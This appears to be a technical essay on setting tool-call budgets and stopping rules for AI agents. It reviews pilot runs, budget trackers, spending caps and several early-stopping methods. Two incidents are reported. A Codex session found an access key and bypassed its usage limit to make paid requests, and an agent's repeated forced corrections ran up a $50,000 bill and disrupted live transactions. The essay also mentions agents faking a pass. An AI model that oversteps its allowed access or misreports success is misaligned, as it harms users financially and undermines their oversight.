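It is a poor assumption for most real runs that every call is equally likely to succeed, because agents often have to prepare first. In one of Dragic's examples, the agent lists the tables, searches for two terms, reads three entries and runs a query before it answers on the tenth action. The first few calls could not have produced an answer, so their failure is not evidence about whether the question can be answered.

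A rule that looks only one call ahead would stop such a run before it began, because the first call has no chance of success. The user has to compare the expected benefit of the whole run with its cost. In the example with 30% unreachable tasks, a run capped at nine calls has an average net gain worth 6.4 calls. The run is still worth starting if it needs five calls of preparation first, which raise the cap to 14, but not if it needs seven.

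Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose that half the reachable tasks are easy, with a 35% chance of success per call, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. The average is still 20%, but the agent soon solves the easy tasks. The remaining failures are mostly hard or unreachable, so the cap falls from nine calls to five.

Calls may also be too similar to count as separate attempts. KeplerAgent's later calls to PySINDy returned the same equations under different settings, so each had much less than the usual chance of success. An agent that keeps getting the same results should stop after fewer calls than the formula gives.

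The formula also assumes that every call costs the same. If the growing context raises the price of each successive call by 10% of the first call's price, the seventh call costs 1.6 times as much as the first. Its expected return is only 1.5 times the first call's price, so the cap falls from nine calls to six.

Some of these corrections raise the cap and others lower it, and few users will know the numbers in advance. The formula is most useful for making a first guess and for seeing how the cap should change with the odds or the stakes.

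### Setting the cap from pilot runs

A user with many similar tasks can measure the odds directly by running a few of the tasks with different budgets. Dragic and colleagues tested budgets of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 calls on two sets of questions about their factory. They counted a question as truncated if the agent used up its budget without choosing to answer.

| Set | Questions | Truncated at 10 calls | Truncated at 30 calls | Average turns once truncation was rare |
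|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 148 | 62 | 3 | About 11 |
| Extra large | 258 | 118 | 11 | About 13 |

On both sets, accuracy rose sharply between 10 and 30 calls and then levelled off. On the larger set, accuracy was only 63.6% at 10 calls. Dragic and colleagues conclude that about 30 calls are enough for these data.

That is more than twice the average number of turns, so the average makes a poor cap. With a budget of 10, close to the average, the agent ran out of turns on more than 40% of questions in both sets. Raising the cap from 30 to 50 added few turns here, because the agent usually stopped by itself long before either limit.

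A larger budget would add many more tool calls to a run if its target were unreachable. Every question in Dragic's benchmark has an answer, because a model wrote each question only after the database query it had written returned a usable result. When all tasks are reachable, the share of truncated runs falls towards zero as the budget grows. If a third of the targets were out of reach, that share would level off at about a third, and each of those runs would use every call added to the budget.

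A pilot that includes doubtful targets therefore has to count the price of each extra success. Suppose a user makes 40 pilot runs with a cap of 40 calls, and 24 of them meet the target:

| Calls | Runs that met the target | Calls spent by all active runs | Calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 12 | About 350 | 29 |
| 11–20 | 8 | About 240 | 30 |
| 21–30 | 3 | About 190 | 62 |
| 31–40 | 1 | About 165 | 165 |

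If a success is worth 50 calls, the cap should be about 20. The user would give up four successes and save roughly 350 calls.

One pilot with a large budget is enough to draw the whole curve, because the log of a 40-call run also contains its results after 10 and 20 calls. This doesn't work if the agent knows its budget, since an agent with 10 calls left may behave differently from one with 30. Dragic's agent knew its budget, so each budget needed its own test.

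A small pilot gives only an imprecise estimate of how often runs succeed late. If none of 40 runs succeeds after call 20, the true share of runs that would could still be as high as 7%. The successes should also be real, because lucky passes on a small validation set would make the curve look better than it is.

The result applies only to the agent and tools in the pilot. In Dragic's main test, DeepSeek V4-Flash averaged 14.8 calls per question, of which 0.7% failed, while GPT-5 Nano averaged 11.1, of which 10.2% failed. If failed calls count against the budget, a model that often misformats its calls has fewer useful ones. Published caps range from KeplerAgent's ten iterations to LegoSR's 400 steps, even though both agents look for equations. Copying a cap from another system is therefore little better than guessing.

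### Telling the agent its budget

A harness can enforce a cap that the agent doesn't know about, but an agent that knows its budget can plan. Liu and colleagues found that agents without this information often stopped early with most of their budget unused. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Raising the limit for each tool from 30 calls to 100 increased the average number of searches only from 13.8 to 14.2.

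At the start, their Budget Tracker adds brief advice to the context on how the agent should use its tools when it has a lot of budget left and when it has little. After each tool result, the harness adds the number of calls used and remaining for each tool, with a reminder to make the best use of the remaining calls.

With a budget of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised average accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, but chance alone is unlikely to produce gains in all nine combinations. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp with different budgets.

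| Arrangement | Budget per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Pages read | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| No tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

With the tracker and a budget of 10 calls per tool, the agent did as well as it had with a budget of 100 and no tracker, and it cost 31% less. But at a budget of 10, each question cost more with the tracker than without it, because the agent used more of its budget. The extra cost is worthwhile when the answer exists and the agent tends to quit too soon. When the target is unreachable, the tracker could prolong a run that should stop early. In the earlier experiment with failing search tools, stating a budget led many agents to keep going until the deadline.

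Liu and colleagues also built a more elaborate system, BATS, that uses the budget in planning and checking:

1. The agent divides the clues in a question into those that can suggest candidates and those that can only confirm one.
2. It keeps a plan in the form of a branching checklist, including failed steps so that it doesn't repeat them, and adjusts the plan to the remaining budget.
3. When it proposes an answer, a checking step marks each requirement of the question as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify.
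4. The checking step then accepts the answer, continues on the same path or switches to another. It switches if it finds a contradiction or if the budget is too small to pursue the current path.
5. If the work goes on, a short summary replaces the full history in the context.
6. When any budget runs out, a model picks the best of the verified answers.

BATS was reportedly more accurate than competing methods, made fewer calls and cost less overall. The fourth step would help an agent that fits equations, since it makes the agent abandon a weak approach while enough budget remains to try another. But BATS has no way to declare a question unanswerable, so an impossible task would use up the budget. BATS also keeps running after it accepts an answer, which makes sense when the answer can't be confirmed. An equation-fitting agent, though, can stop once an equation meets the target and passes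 a held-out check.

Agents that know their budget don't necessarily keep to it. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) told six open models that they had $10,000 for a whole set of questions and gave them a price for each tool call. With 500 questions and a price of $25, for example, the budget covered 400 calls. Most models made fewer calls as the price rose, but they systematically went over the limit. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to it. Gemma3-27B and another Qwen model often exceeded it even at prices above $50, when the budget covered fewer than 200 calls. When the prompt only implied the limit, every model failed to control its spending.

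Keeping to this budget was harder than following a countdown within one run, because it covered many separate questions. The result still shows that stating a budget in the prompt doesn't enforce it. The models also used the tool poorly, often on questions they could have answered without it. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a small program to predict from a model's internal state whether it needed the tool, and gave the calls to the questions with the greatest predicted need. With calls for 40% of the questions about named people and things, this raised the second Qwen model's score from 0.74 to 0.78. Most gains were small, but the principle also applies to someone with one budget for many fitting runs, who shouldn't let the first few runs use it all.

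### Keeping calls for the final answer

An agent that spends its last tool call on another attempt may be unable to submit its best result. The harness should therefore stop the search early enough for the agent to submit that result before the run ends.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues reserve up to two replies for this purpose. When the search budget runs out, the harness disables analysis and new submissions, and the agent can only finish any outstanding summary and nominate one of its earlier proposals. If it fails to do that in time, the run counts as unsuccessful. The agent always has something to nominate, because its first submission must be AlphaFold's standard input.

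Huang and colleagues instead take the reserve out of the 30 turns. On the last turn, the agent receives a notice that the harness will accept only a final formula. If the reply has the wrong format, the agent gets one retry. If that also fails, the task scores zero, the same as for a useless formula. GPT-6 returned a working formula in 98.3% of its 236 runs, and the lowest rate among the 14 models was 90.3%. The remaining runs include some with no submission and some whose formula did not work.

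Without the forced turn, a run that found a good formula on turn 12 and kept trying to improve it could score zero. This would be the normal outcome for an agent with an unreachable target, since it never has a reason to submit. Reserving part of the budget for a forced submission lets the run produce a usable result, though one that falls short of the target.

Choosing which result to submit also takes some care. Huang and colleagues scored the formulas that each agent had tried during its runs, on a scale where 0.5 matches the best published formula and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini's submissions scored 0.14 lower on average than the best formula it had tried, while the difference was only 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. As with the agents on MLE-bench, part of this loss is unavoidable. But weaker models had often found formulas as good as the leading models' and then submitted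 worse ones.

A harness that records every validation score can reduce this loss by listing the best few results in the last prompt, and it can submit the top one itself if the agent's final reply is unusable. With a budget of 30 calls for the equation example, the harness might disable new searches after call 26. The remaining four calls would cover two repeats of the best search with new random seeds, one submission, and one retry. The harness can run the held-out check itself, outside the budget.

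### Caps, alerts and accounts that refill

Some spending limits only send a warning, and others replenish the money the agent has used, so neither kind will stop a run. An incident in Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security specialists, shows how quickly an agent can spend when nothing stops it.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent at a global financial-services company that looked for discrepancies in the company's accounts and could read and change its billing databases. The agent found a corrupted null value, an entry that should have marked missing data, and called a formatting tool, which failed. It then tried repeatedly to force a correction. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions. No attacker was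 involved. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the same cost.

The agent made more than four calls a second, at an average of about $3.30 each, so a cap of 100 calls would have limited the bill to about $330. A one-hour time limit would have saved nothing, and someone checking the spending every morning would have found the whole $50,000 already gone. The cap would also have limited the damage to the databases, although an agent with permission to change live records can do harm with its first few calls.

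An alert notifies someone that spending has passed a certain level, but it doesn't stop the agent, and it may arrive late. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, reports that on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, a log records a model call within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data about a day later. AWS can also block further use automatically when spending passes a budget, but it checks only when it refreshes its budget figures, so heavy use can continue for hours. An alert based on the number of calls is therefore much faster than one based on the bill.

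A limit in the provider's settings may not be a hard cap either. Morales reported in Tom's Hardware, a technology site, that a Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap was billed $18,000. An attacker using an exposed access key caused the charges, but a looping agent could send requests just as fast.

An account that refills automatically puts no limit on spending. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes a large job of analysing images and videos that a user split among ten sessions of Codex, the company's coding agent. When one session reached the subscription's usage limit, it found an access key in a settings file and wrote programs that sent the remaining work to OpenAI's pay-per-use service. In one day these programs made 1,917 requests, which cost about $453. The account charged the user's card three times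 to top up its balance, and the month's bill came to $812.47, although the user had set a limit of $600.

Codex's log of requests contained none of this, because the programs made the calls rather than the agent. A tool-call budget would have missed them too, because a single call to run a program can send thousands of paid requests. This is only one user's account, but any agent that can run code and find a key could do the same.

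The harness's count of calls therefore needs to be backed by a limit outside the harness. The user can give each run its own access key with a small prepaid balance, turn off automatic top-ups and keep other keys out of the agent's reach. The balance then caps paid requests from any program, as long as the service deducts charges promptly and refuses requests once the balance runs out.

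## Stopping before the budget runs out

A tool-call budget ends every run, but an agent whose target is out of reach will spend all of it. A rule based on the run's own progress can end such a run sooner, but it may also stop a run that would have succeeded (a false abort) or continue one that will fail (a false continue). Adjusting the rule to reduce one error usually increases the other, so the right setting, like the right budget, depends on how much a success is worth. The harness should enforce the rule, since agents often carry on after recognizing that they are failing.

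### Patience

The simplest rule stops a run after k attempts in a row without a real improvement, where k is called the patience. The harness keeps a reference score, initially the first attempt's score, and a count that starts at zero. If a new score beats the reference by more than a minimum improvement d, it becomes the new reference and the count returns to zero. Otherwise the reference stays the same and the count goes up by one, and the run ends when the count reaches k. Because smaller gains don't change the reference, they can add up to more than d and reset the count.

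The rule needs only the scores and an estimate of their measurement error, which determines the minimum improvement, d. If two classifiers are scored on the same n cases, and exactly one of them is right on m of those, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about (√m)/n. With 1,000 cases and 40 such disagreements, that is 0.63 percentage points, so setting d to 1 point would filter out most improvements due to chance.

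A smaller minimum lets noise restart the count. Suppose that every attempt has the same true accuracy, and that the scores on 1,000 cases are 91.8, 91.2, 92.0, 91.5, 91.7, 92.2, 91.4, 91.9, 91.6, 92.5, 91.3, 92.0, 91.8, 91.5 and 92.1%. With a patience of five, the two settings give very different runs:

| Minimum improvement | Attempts that restart the count | The run ends after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | None | Attempt 6 |
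| 0.1 points | 3, 6 and 10 | Attempt 15 |

If the stopping rule sets no minimum improvement, even a very large validation set doesn't prevent noise from producing new best scores. If the attempts are equally good and their scores independent, attempt n has a 1 in n chance of being the best so far, however small the noise. An agent that set a record on its tenth attempt therefore has a 50% chance of setting another in the next ten by luck alone.

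A patience rule can also end a run just before a breakthrough. Suppose an agent searching for an equation gets errors of 12%, 7% and 5.0% on its first three attempts, and the next eight all fall between 5.0% and 5.2%. A patience of eight ends the run after attempt 11. If the agent would have tried a product of two variables on attempt 12 and reached 0.82%, the rule stopped it one attempt before it met its target of 0.85%. The agent that worked on Amazon's book recommender eventually got past a plateau like this.

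Logs of earlier successful runs can help in choosing k. For each run, the user finds the longest stretch of attempts without an improvement before the run succeeded. If that stretch was nine attempts or fewer in 22 of 24 successful runs, and 14 and 17 in the other two, a patience of ten would have stopped those two before they succeeded. Saving both would require a patience of 18, which would add eight attempts to every failing run that the budget didn't end first.

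### When the possible gain is smaller than the measurement error

A fixed patience does not depend on how much the result could still improve. *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Makarova, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a stopping rule that does. The rule applies to tuning, the search for a learning program's best settings, which can take up much of a run when an agent builds a classifier.

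The rule relies on cross-validation, which splits the data into parts called folds, often ten. The program trains once for each fold, leaving that fold out and using it for scoring, and the final score is the average. This average has a statistical error of its own, and an improvement smaller than that may not carry over to new data. The rule therefore compares two quantities:

1. The largest plausible gain. Bayesian optimization, a common tuning method, fits a statistical model to the scores so far, and the model gives a plausible range of error for every setting, tried or not. The gain is at most the lowest upper limit among the tried settings minus the lowest lower limit among all settings.
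2. The statistical error of the score. With F equal folds whose errors have a standard deviation of s, it is about s × √(1/F + 1/(F − 1)), or 0.46s for ten folds.

Tuning stops when the possible gain falls below the threshold. For example, if the errors on ten folds have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the threshold is 0.92 points. Suppose the lowest upper limit on error among the tried settings is 8.4%, and no setting is likely to get below 7.0%. The possible gain is 1.4 points, so tuning continues. Under the model, though, no setting is likely to reach 95% accuracy, since that would require an error of 5%.

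Makarova and colleagues compared their rule with patience on 19 small datasets and two kinds of learning program, with a budget of 200 rounds. Their version of patience required no minimum improvement. The loss in the table is relative, so a loss of 3% means a test error of 10% rose to about 10.3%.

| Rule | Random forest: time saved | Random forest: loss | XGBoost: time saved | XGBoost: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
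| Patience of 10 | 84% | 3.1% | 84% | 5.1% |
| Patience of 30 | 69% | 2.2% | 67% | 2.6% |
| Patience of 50 | 50% | 1.5% | 50% | 2.1% |
| Cross-validation rule | 32% | 0.4% | 14% | 0.3% |

The cross-validation rule saved much less time but lost almost no accuracy. The time it saved varied widely between datasets, because it stopped early only where the model predicted little further improvement. In some experiments, stopping early lowered the test error, because further tuning overfit the validation data.

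The weak point is the statistical model. In another set of tests, Makarova and colleagues replaced the cross-validation error with a tolerance chosen by the user. With the loosest tolerance, 41 of 200 runs stopped while a setting better by more than the tolerance was still available. With the strictest, the rule stopped 112 runs, 12 of them with such a setting still available. *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (Wilson, 2024) gives a related rule, which stops once the model assigns a high enough probability to a tried setting being within a chosen distance of the best. Wilson warns that with a bad model, rules of this kind can stop much too soon or far too late.

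The rule also needs about 20 attempts before the model is usable, and a fixed range of settings to search. An agent that tunes a known program has such a range, but one that writes a new program on each attempt doesn't, so the rule can't set a limit on how good the next program could be.

### Weighing the expected gain against the cost

A possible gain may be real and still not be worth its price. The economist Martin Weitzman solved an idealized version of this problem, known as Pandora's box, in 1979. Someone faces several closed boxes, knows the odds of each prize and the cost of opening each box, and may keep only the best prize found. The solution gives each box a reservation value g, the prize in hand at which opening the box would only just be worthwhile:

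average of max(prize − g, 0) = cost of opening the box.

The best strategy is to open the boxes in order of g, starting with the highest, and to stop once the best prize so far is at least as large as the g of every closed box. Suppose that an agent could try three ways to improve a classifier, and that the user will keep only the best result:

| Method | Cost of trying it | Value if it works | Chance that it works | Reservation value |
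|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input features | $2 | $20 | 20% | $10 |
| A larger model | $1 | $10 | 50% | $8 |
| A longer tuning run | $1 | $6 | 50% | $4 |

For the new features, 0.2 × (20 − g) = 2 gives a reservation value of g = $10. The agent should try them first, even though the larger model earns more on average after costs ($4 versus $2). If the features work, the run ends with $20. If they don't, the agent tries the larger model. If that works, the agent stops with $10, because the tuning run's reservation value is only $4. This plan earns $6.00 on average, while starting with the larger model earns at most $5.80.

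The strategy is optimal only if the boxes are independent, whereas the result of one tuning attempt usually says something about similar settings. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, adapted it by recalculating the values after every result. Their rule stops when, for every untried setting,

expected improvement over the best result so far ≤ cost of trying it.

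To compare a setting's expected improvement with the computing time it takes, the user has to convert that time into units of the score. Someone who would spend 1,000 seconds of computing to gain 1 percentage point of accuracy should try a setting that takes 200 seconds only if its expected improvement is more than 0.2 points.

With a suitable method for choosing settings, the rule guarantees that the average result after costs is no worse than that of stopping after the first attempt. This guarantee is weak, but many other combinations of stopping rule and method failed to meet it in the tests. The rule was among the best three of seven rules on 21 to 28 of 35 tuning tasks, depending on the price of computing and the method for choosing settings. In a separate count, it stopped before the limit of 200 attempts in 97% of 600 runs, while the rule from Makarova and colleagues often reached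 the limit. But on two of three image datasets, simple rules, including stopping after five attempts without improvement, gave better results after costs.

Early in a run, the model changes so much that it can trigger a stop by mistake. Xie and colleagues therefore don't allow a stop during the first 20 attempts, and in harder searches they average the signal over 20 attempts. A run with a budget of 30 calls would be mostly over before it was allowed to stop.

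Looking only one step ahead causes another problem, because some steps help only in combination. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how many tools to give an agent before it starts a task that may need several. They trained a small program on the difference in value between stopping at the current tool and stopping at the best later point. In a live test on customer-service tasks, the agent received 4.4 tools on average instead of 7 and succeeded about as often. The researchers trained the program on tasks whose necessary tools they already knew, and someone starting a new kind of run won't have that information.

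### Forecasts learned from earlier runs

A user with records of many similar runs can train a program to forecast the gain from continuing. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GainCtrl*, did this for agents that may make up to 15 separate attempts at a task and keep the best. At fixed points in each attempt, the program estimates

expected gain = average of max(Y − r, 0),

where Y is the score that the attempt would reach if it continued and r is the best score so far. If r is 0.8 and the attempt is equally likely to end at 0.6 or 0.9, the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The harness ends the attempt when the forecast is at or below a threshold, and the agent starts again from the beginning if it has attempts left.

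The forecast comes from a large set of decision trees, which use the agent's actions and simple statistics about its progress. It takes about a hundredth of a second on an ordinary processor and needs no access to the language model's internals. But training the trees takes a lot of data. Zhao and colleagues used three full attempts at each of 897 to 2,220 tasks, depending on the environment, and then 200 more tasks to find the threshold that saved the most tokens while losing at most 2% of the quality.

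The tests covered three models in three simulated environments: an online shop, a set of science experiments and a household. With 15 attempts allowed, the program saved 37–73% of the tokens and kept 95.5–98.8% of the quality. The loss exceeded the 2% allowance in six of the nine combinations of model and environment, so a user with a firm limit on lost quality should set the threshold for a loss smaller than that limit. With only one recorded attempt per training task, the savings were 22–65%.

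Zhao and colleagues calculated all these results from recorded attempts, cutting each one off where the rule would have stopped it. They counted only the language model's tokens, not the resources used to run and reset the environment.

If a task is impossible, the program shortens each attempt, but the agent still starts all 15 because only a perfect score ends the task early. The forecasts also depend on the tasks in the training data, so a program trained only on reachable targets could easily be too optimistic about an unreachable one.

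### Asking the agent whether it can still succeed

A simpler forecast is to ask the model itself. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents know how much more a task will cost and whether they can still finish it. The test had three steps:

1. An agent worked on a task, and the researchers recorded the whole run, including the tokens or other resources that each turn used.
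2. For every turn except the last, they showed the same model the record up to that point, together with the budget and the amount used so far. The model had to give a range for the remaining cost or answer "impossible".
3. They compared each answer with what happened in the rest of the run.

Because the questions were asked about a recording, they did not add to the resources used on the task. The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Newer versions have since replaced all five. The models solved box-pushing puzzles, answered questions with a search tool, fixed faults in real software and managed a simulated warehouse. Each model made 64 runs on the software tasks and 128 in each of the other three environments.

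The models recognized failure late. On runs that went on to fail, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Predictions of success dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save. On the search questions, three of the five models never correctly identified a failing run. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated how much more budget a run would need more often than they overestimated it.

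Across all 20 combinations, the correlation between a model's success at a task and its accuracy in predicting that success was only about 0.35. On the software tasks, for example, Opus solved the most problems, but Gemini was best at predicting whether a run would succeed, and GPT-5.2 most often gave a range that contained the true cost.

The answers were still useful for stopping. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended each run at the first "impossible":

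| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped early | False aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The rule lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The false-abort figures are the share of answers given during successful runs that were "impossible". One such answer ends a run, so a long run has more chances to end by mistake. The savings were largest for the warehouse and software tasks and close to zero for the search questions, where most runs were too short for a warning to help.

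GPT-5.2 Instant saved more than twice as large a share of tokens as Opus, but its false-abort rate was three times as high. Suppose that 40 out of 100 runs fail, each after 30 calls. GPT-5.2's answers would save about 770 of those 1,200 calls, and Opus's about 340. The false-abort rates suggest that GPT-5.2 would lose 4.2 points of success and Opus 1.6. If so, GPT-5.2 would save 430 more calls than Opus but lose 2.6 more successes. Its more aggressive stopping would then be better unless a success was worth more than about 165 calls.

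These savings come from replayed runs, so they leave out the compute needed to ask the question at every turn. They also don't show how an agent would behave if it answered the question during its own run. In most of the environments, "impossible" meant impossible within the budget. The warehouse test came closer to an unreachable target, because in half the cases the researchers set a combination of cash target and limits that the recorded run had not met. But none of the tasks had a target that noise in the data ruled out, and an agent that doesn't know the noise level has little basis for recognizing such a target.

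When Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples from the box puzzles, its accuracy at predicting success rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Training by trial and error alone failed, in some cases because the model learned to answer "impossible" every time. Models trained in one environment kept only 17–36% of their score in another, so a user would need to train on recorded runs of the same kind of task.

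### When the checker and the repairer both make mistakes

Some agents have no measured score. Instead, one model checks an answer and another repairs it, until the checker accepts. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe such a loop with four probabilities: that the checker accepts a wrong answer, that it rejects a right one, that a repair fixes a wrong answer (α), and that a repair breaks a right one (β). If b is the probability that the current answer is right, one more repair changes it by

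(1 − b)α − bβ.

This is positive only while b is below α/(α + β), so VRR-Stop stops repairing once b reaches that value. It estimates b by running the checker on the same answer eight times and correcting for the checker's error rates.

The limit depends heavily on the repairer. In one test on school mathematics problems, repairs fixed 42% of wrong answers and broke 2% of right ones, so it made sense to continue until b reached about 95%. A stress test changed numbers or conditions in the repairer's copy of each problem. Repairs then fixed 32% of wrong answers and broke 79% of right ones, which put the limit at 29%. About 70% of first answers in this test were right, and an answer that the checker had rejected once still had a 39% chance of being right. Because that was above the limit, the loop should have kept the rejected answer.

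Acceptance can rise while the answers get worse. Suppose a checker accepts 82% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones. If 70% of answers are right, it accepts about 68% of all answers. If repairs then reduce the share of right answers to 50%, but make the wrong answers convincing enough that 80% of them pass, acceptance rises to 81%. In one case from the stress test, a correct answer of $75 got four of eight votes. The repairer, working from the altered problem, changed it to $40, which was wrong but got six votes.

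The table shows the share of final answers that were right. The last column shows results for VRR-Guard, a fallback that replaces an answer only if the new one gets at least five more of the eight votes than the old one.

| Test | No repair | Five repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal repairs | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Altered problems | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
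| Altered problems, weak checker | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

Forcing five repairs gave the best results when the repairer worked properly, but accuracy collapsed when the repairer was deliberately sabotaged. The size of that collapse reflects the artificial sabotage. In the second test, VRR-Stop's lead over making no repairs could have been due to chance. Even with a much more accurate checker, five forced repairs cut the share of right answers from 72.7% to 9.7%, because the loop repaired every answer regardless of the checker's verdict.

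VRR-Stop failed when the checker could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. In the last row, the checker accepted right answers only 3 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so the method misestimated the checker's error rates and kept repairing. Wu and colleagues recommend testing the checker on labelled answers first and using the fallback if it can't tell right from wrong. VRR-Stop also needs up to 300 labelled pairs of answers from before and after a repair. An agent that fits equations can avoid most of these problems because its harness measures the error of every attempt.

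### When successive drafts barely change

Another sign that a loop has stopped making progress is that it keeps producing nearly the same text. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested a rule based on this in a loop where one model writes an answer and another criticizes it. A separate program turns each draft into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. The distance between successive drafts is

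distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between their embeddings,

which is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction. The loop ends when the distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row.

On 60 questions, the rule saved 38% of the tokens that six full rounds would have used, with almost no change in quality. But returning the first draft saved 86%, and its quality was at least as good. The rule stopped the loop earlier, but the results don't show that the extra rounds were useful. The study was small, used one 8-billion-parameter model, and asked short questions that left little room for improvement.

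For each question, Shrivastava also picked the round with the highest quality score. On a scale from 0 to 1, these rounds scored 0.115 higher on average than the last ones. Some of that difference is luck, since the scores came from a noisy language model judge. The rest is an improvement that the similarity rule couldn't find. A version that also asked the judge about quality after every round used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds, with no better results.

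Similarity between drafts can't show that an answer is correct, because an agent that repeats a mistake also produces similar drafts. A similarity rule could have ended KeplerAgent's repetitive run about halfway through, but it would also have stopped an agent stuck on a wrong formula. The rule can also miss a real change, since changing a plus sign to a minus hardly alters an equation's text but can completely change its predictions. For equations, comparing predictions is safer than comparing text.

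### Choosing between the rules

The figures in this table come from different tasks, so they show how each rule tends to fail but can't rank the rules.

| Rule | False aborts | False continues | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | Breakthroughs after a long plateau | Lucky scores that restart the count | Scores and their measurement error |
| Cross-validation rule | The model underestimates the possible gain, as in 11–20% of stops in one test | The model stays too uncertain to rule out a gain | Fold scores, a fixed range of settings and about 20 attempts |
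| Expected gain against cost | Steps that pay off only together, or an unstable early model | Overestimated gains | The odds and cost of each option, and a price for accuracy |
| GainCtrl | Attempts that would have improved late; total quality loss of 1.2–4.5% | An impossible task still uses every attempt | Recorded attempts at hundreds of similar tasks |
| The model's own "impossible" | 2.2–6.6% of answers during successful runs | 42–63% of failed runs never stopped early | None to use it; recorded runs to measure its errors |
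| VRR-Stop | Wrong answers that the checker makes look right | Harmful repairs when the checker is weak | Repeated checks and up to 300 labelled pairs |
| Similarity | A pause before a new idea | Rewording without improvement | The drafts alone |

For a single run with a measured score, patience is usually the best starting point, because the harness already has the data. It works better when the user also knows the best attainable score. In the equation example, the harness could step in after eight attempts without an improvement of more than 0.03 percentage points. If the error is stuck near the 0.8% limit, the harness should end the run and have the agent submit its best equation. If the error is stuck well above the limit, the harness could tell the agent once to try a different kind of formula, then end the run if the error plateaus again.

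Rules that learn from earlier runs make more sense for someone with hundreds of similar tasks. Even then, the user should let a random sample of runs, perhaps one in ten, continue to the full budget. Otherwise, the user couldn't estimate how many of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

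## Writing the goal so that the agent can stop short of it

A harness can end a hopeless run without the agent's help, but the wording of the goal still affects what the user gets. If the goal allows no ending except success, an agent that falls short has to keep working or pretend it succeeded. If it keeps working, the harness may cut it off before it has explained anything. Prompts alone often fail to make agents stop, so the harness also has to enforce limits.

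The goal should state the target and the reason for it, an estimate of the best attainable score, the budget, the ways the agent may end the task, and what it should report in each case.

### Rewriting the 0.1% rule

Suppose the instruction is "You must reach a MAPE below 0.1%", much like the one in KeplerAgent's prompt. For data with 1% noise and 500 validation points, a better version would be:

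> Find an equation that predicts the measurements. We want the physical law behind them, so choose the shortest equation that fits.
>
> The target is a MAPE of 0.85% or less on the 500 validation points. Repeated measurements show noise of 1%, so we expect even the true equation to miss by about 0.80%. If you get below 0.70%, report a possible fault in the scoring or the noise estimate.
>
> You have 30 tool calls. The harness will block new searches after call 26. If eight attempts in a row gain less than 0.03 points, it will prompt you to try a different kind of formula. If that happens again, it will end the search.
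>
> You may end the run in any of these ways:
>
> - Target met: submit the equation. The harness will check it on held-out data.
> - Target not met: submit your best equation, list the approaches you tried, and name the most promising one you did not try.
> - Target out of reach: submit your best equation and your evidence that the data cannot support the target.
> - Blocked: name the broken tool or the missing file or permission, and say what would fix it.
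>
> In every case, give the error from the harness's log and the number of calls used. Do not remove, smooth or change any validation data. Missing the target is an acceptable result if your report is accurate.

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| The target rises from 0.1% to 0.85% | The true equation now passes in about 97% of samples, where before it never would |
| The goal gives its purpose | The agent has a reason to reject a long equation that merely fits, and can judge which result is most useful if it misses the target |
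| It gives the true equation's expected error | The agent can distinguish an error stuck near the limit from one that leaves room for improvement |
| It asks about errors below 0.70% | A score clearly better than the limit points to a mistake |
| It states the budget and the harness's rules | The agent can plan its calls, and the harness ends the run even if the agent ignores the plan |
| It allows four endings | The agent no longer needs a passing score to finish |
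| It forbids changes to the validation data | Dropping the noisiest points would be an easy way to fake a pass |
| It accepts an accurate report of a miss | The agent doesn't have to choose between honesty and following its instructions |

The goal separates "not met" from "out of reach" because the user would respond differently to each. If the agent ran out of calls, a longer run or a better tool might help. If the data can't support the target, the user needs better data or a different target.

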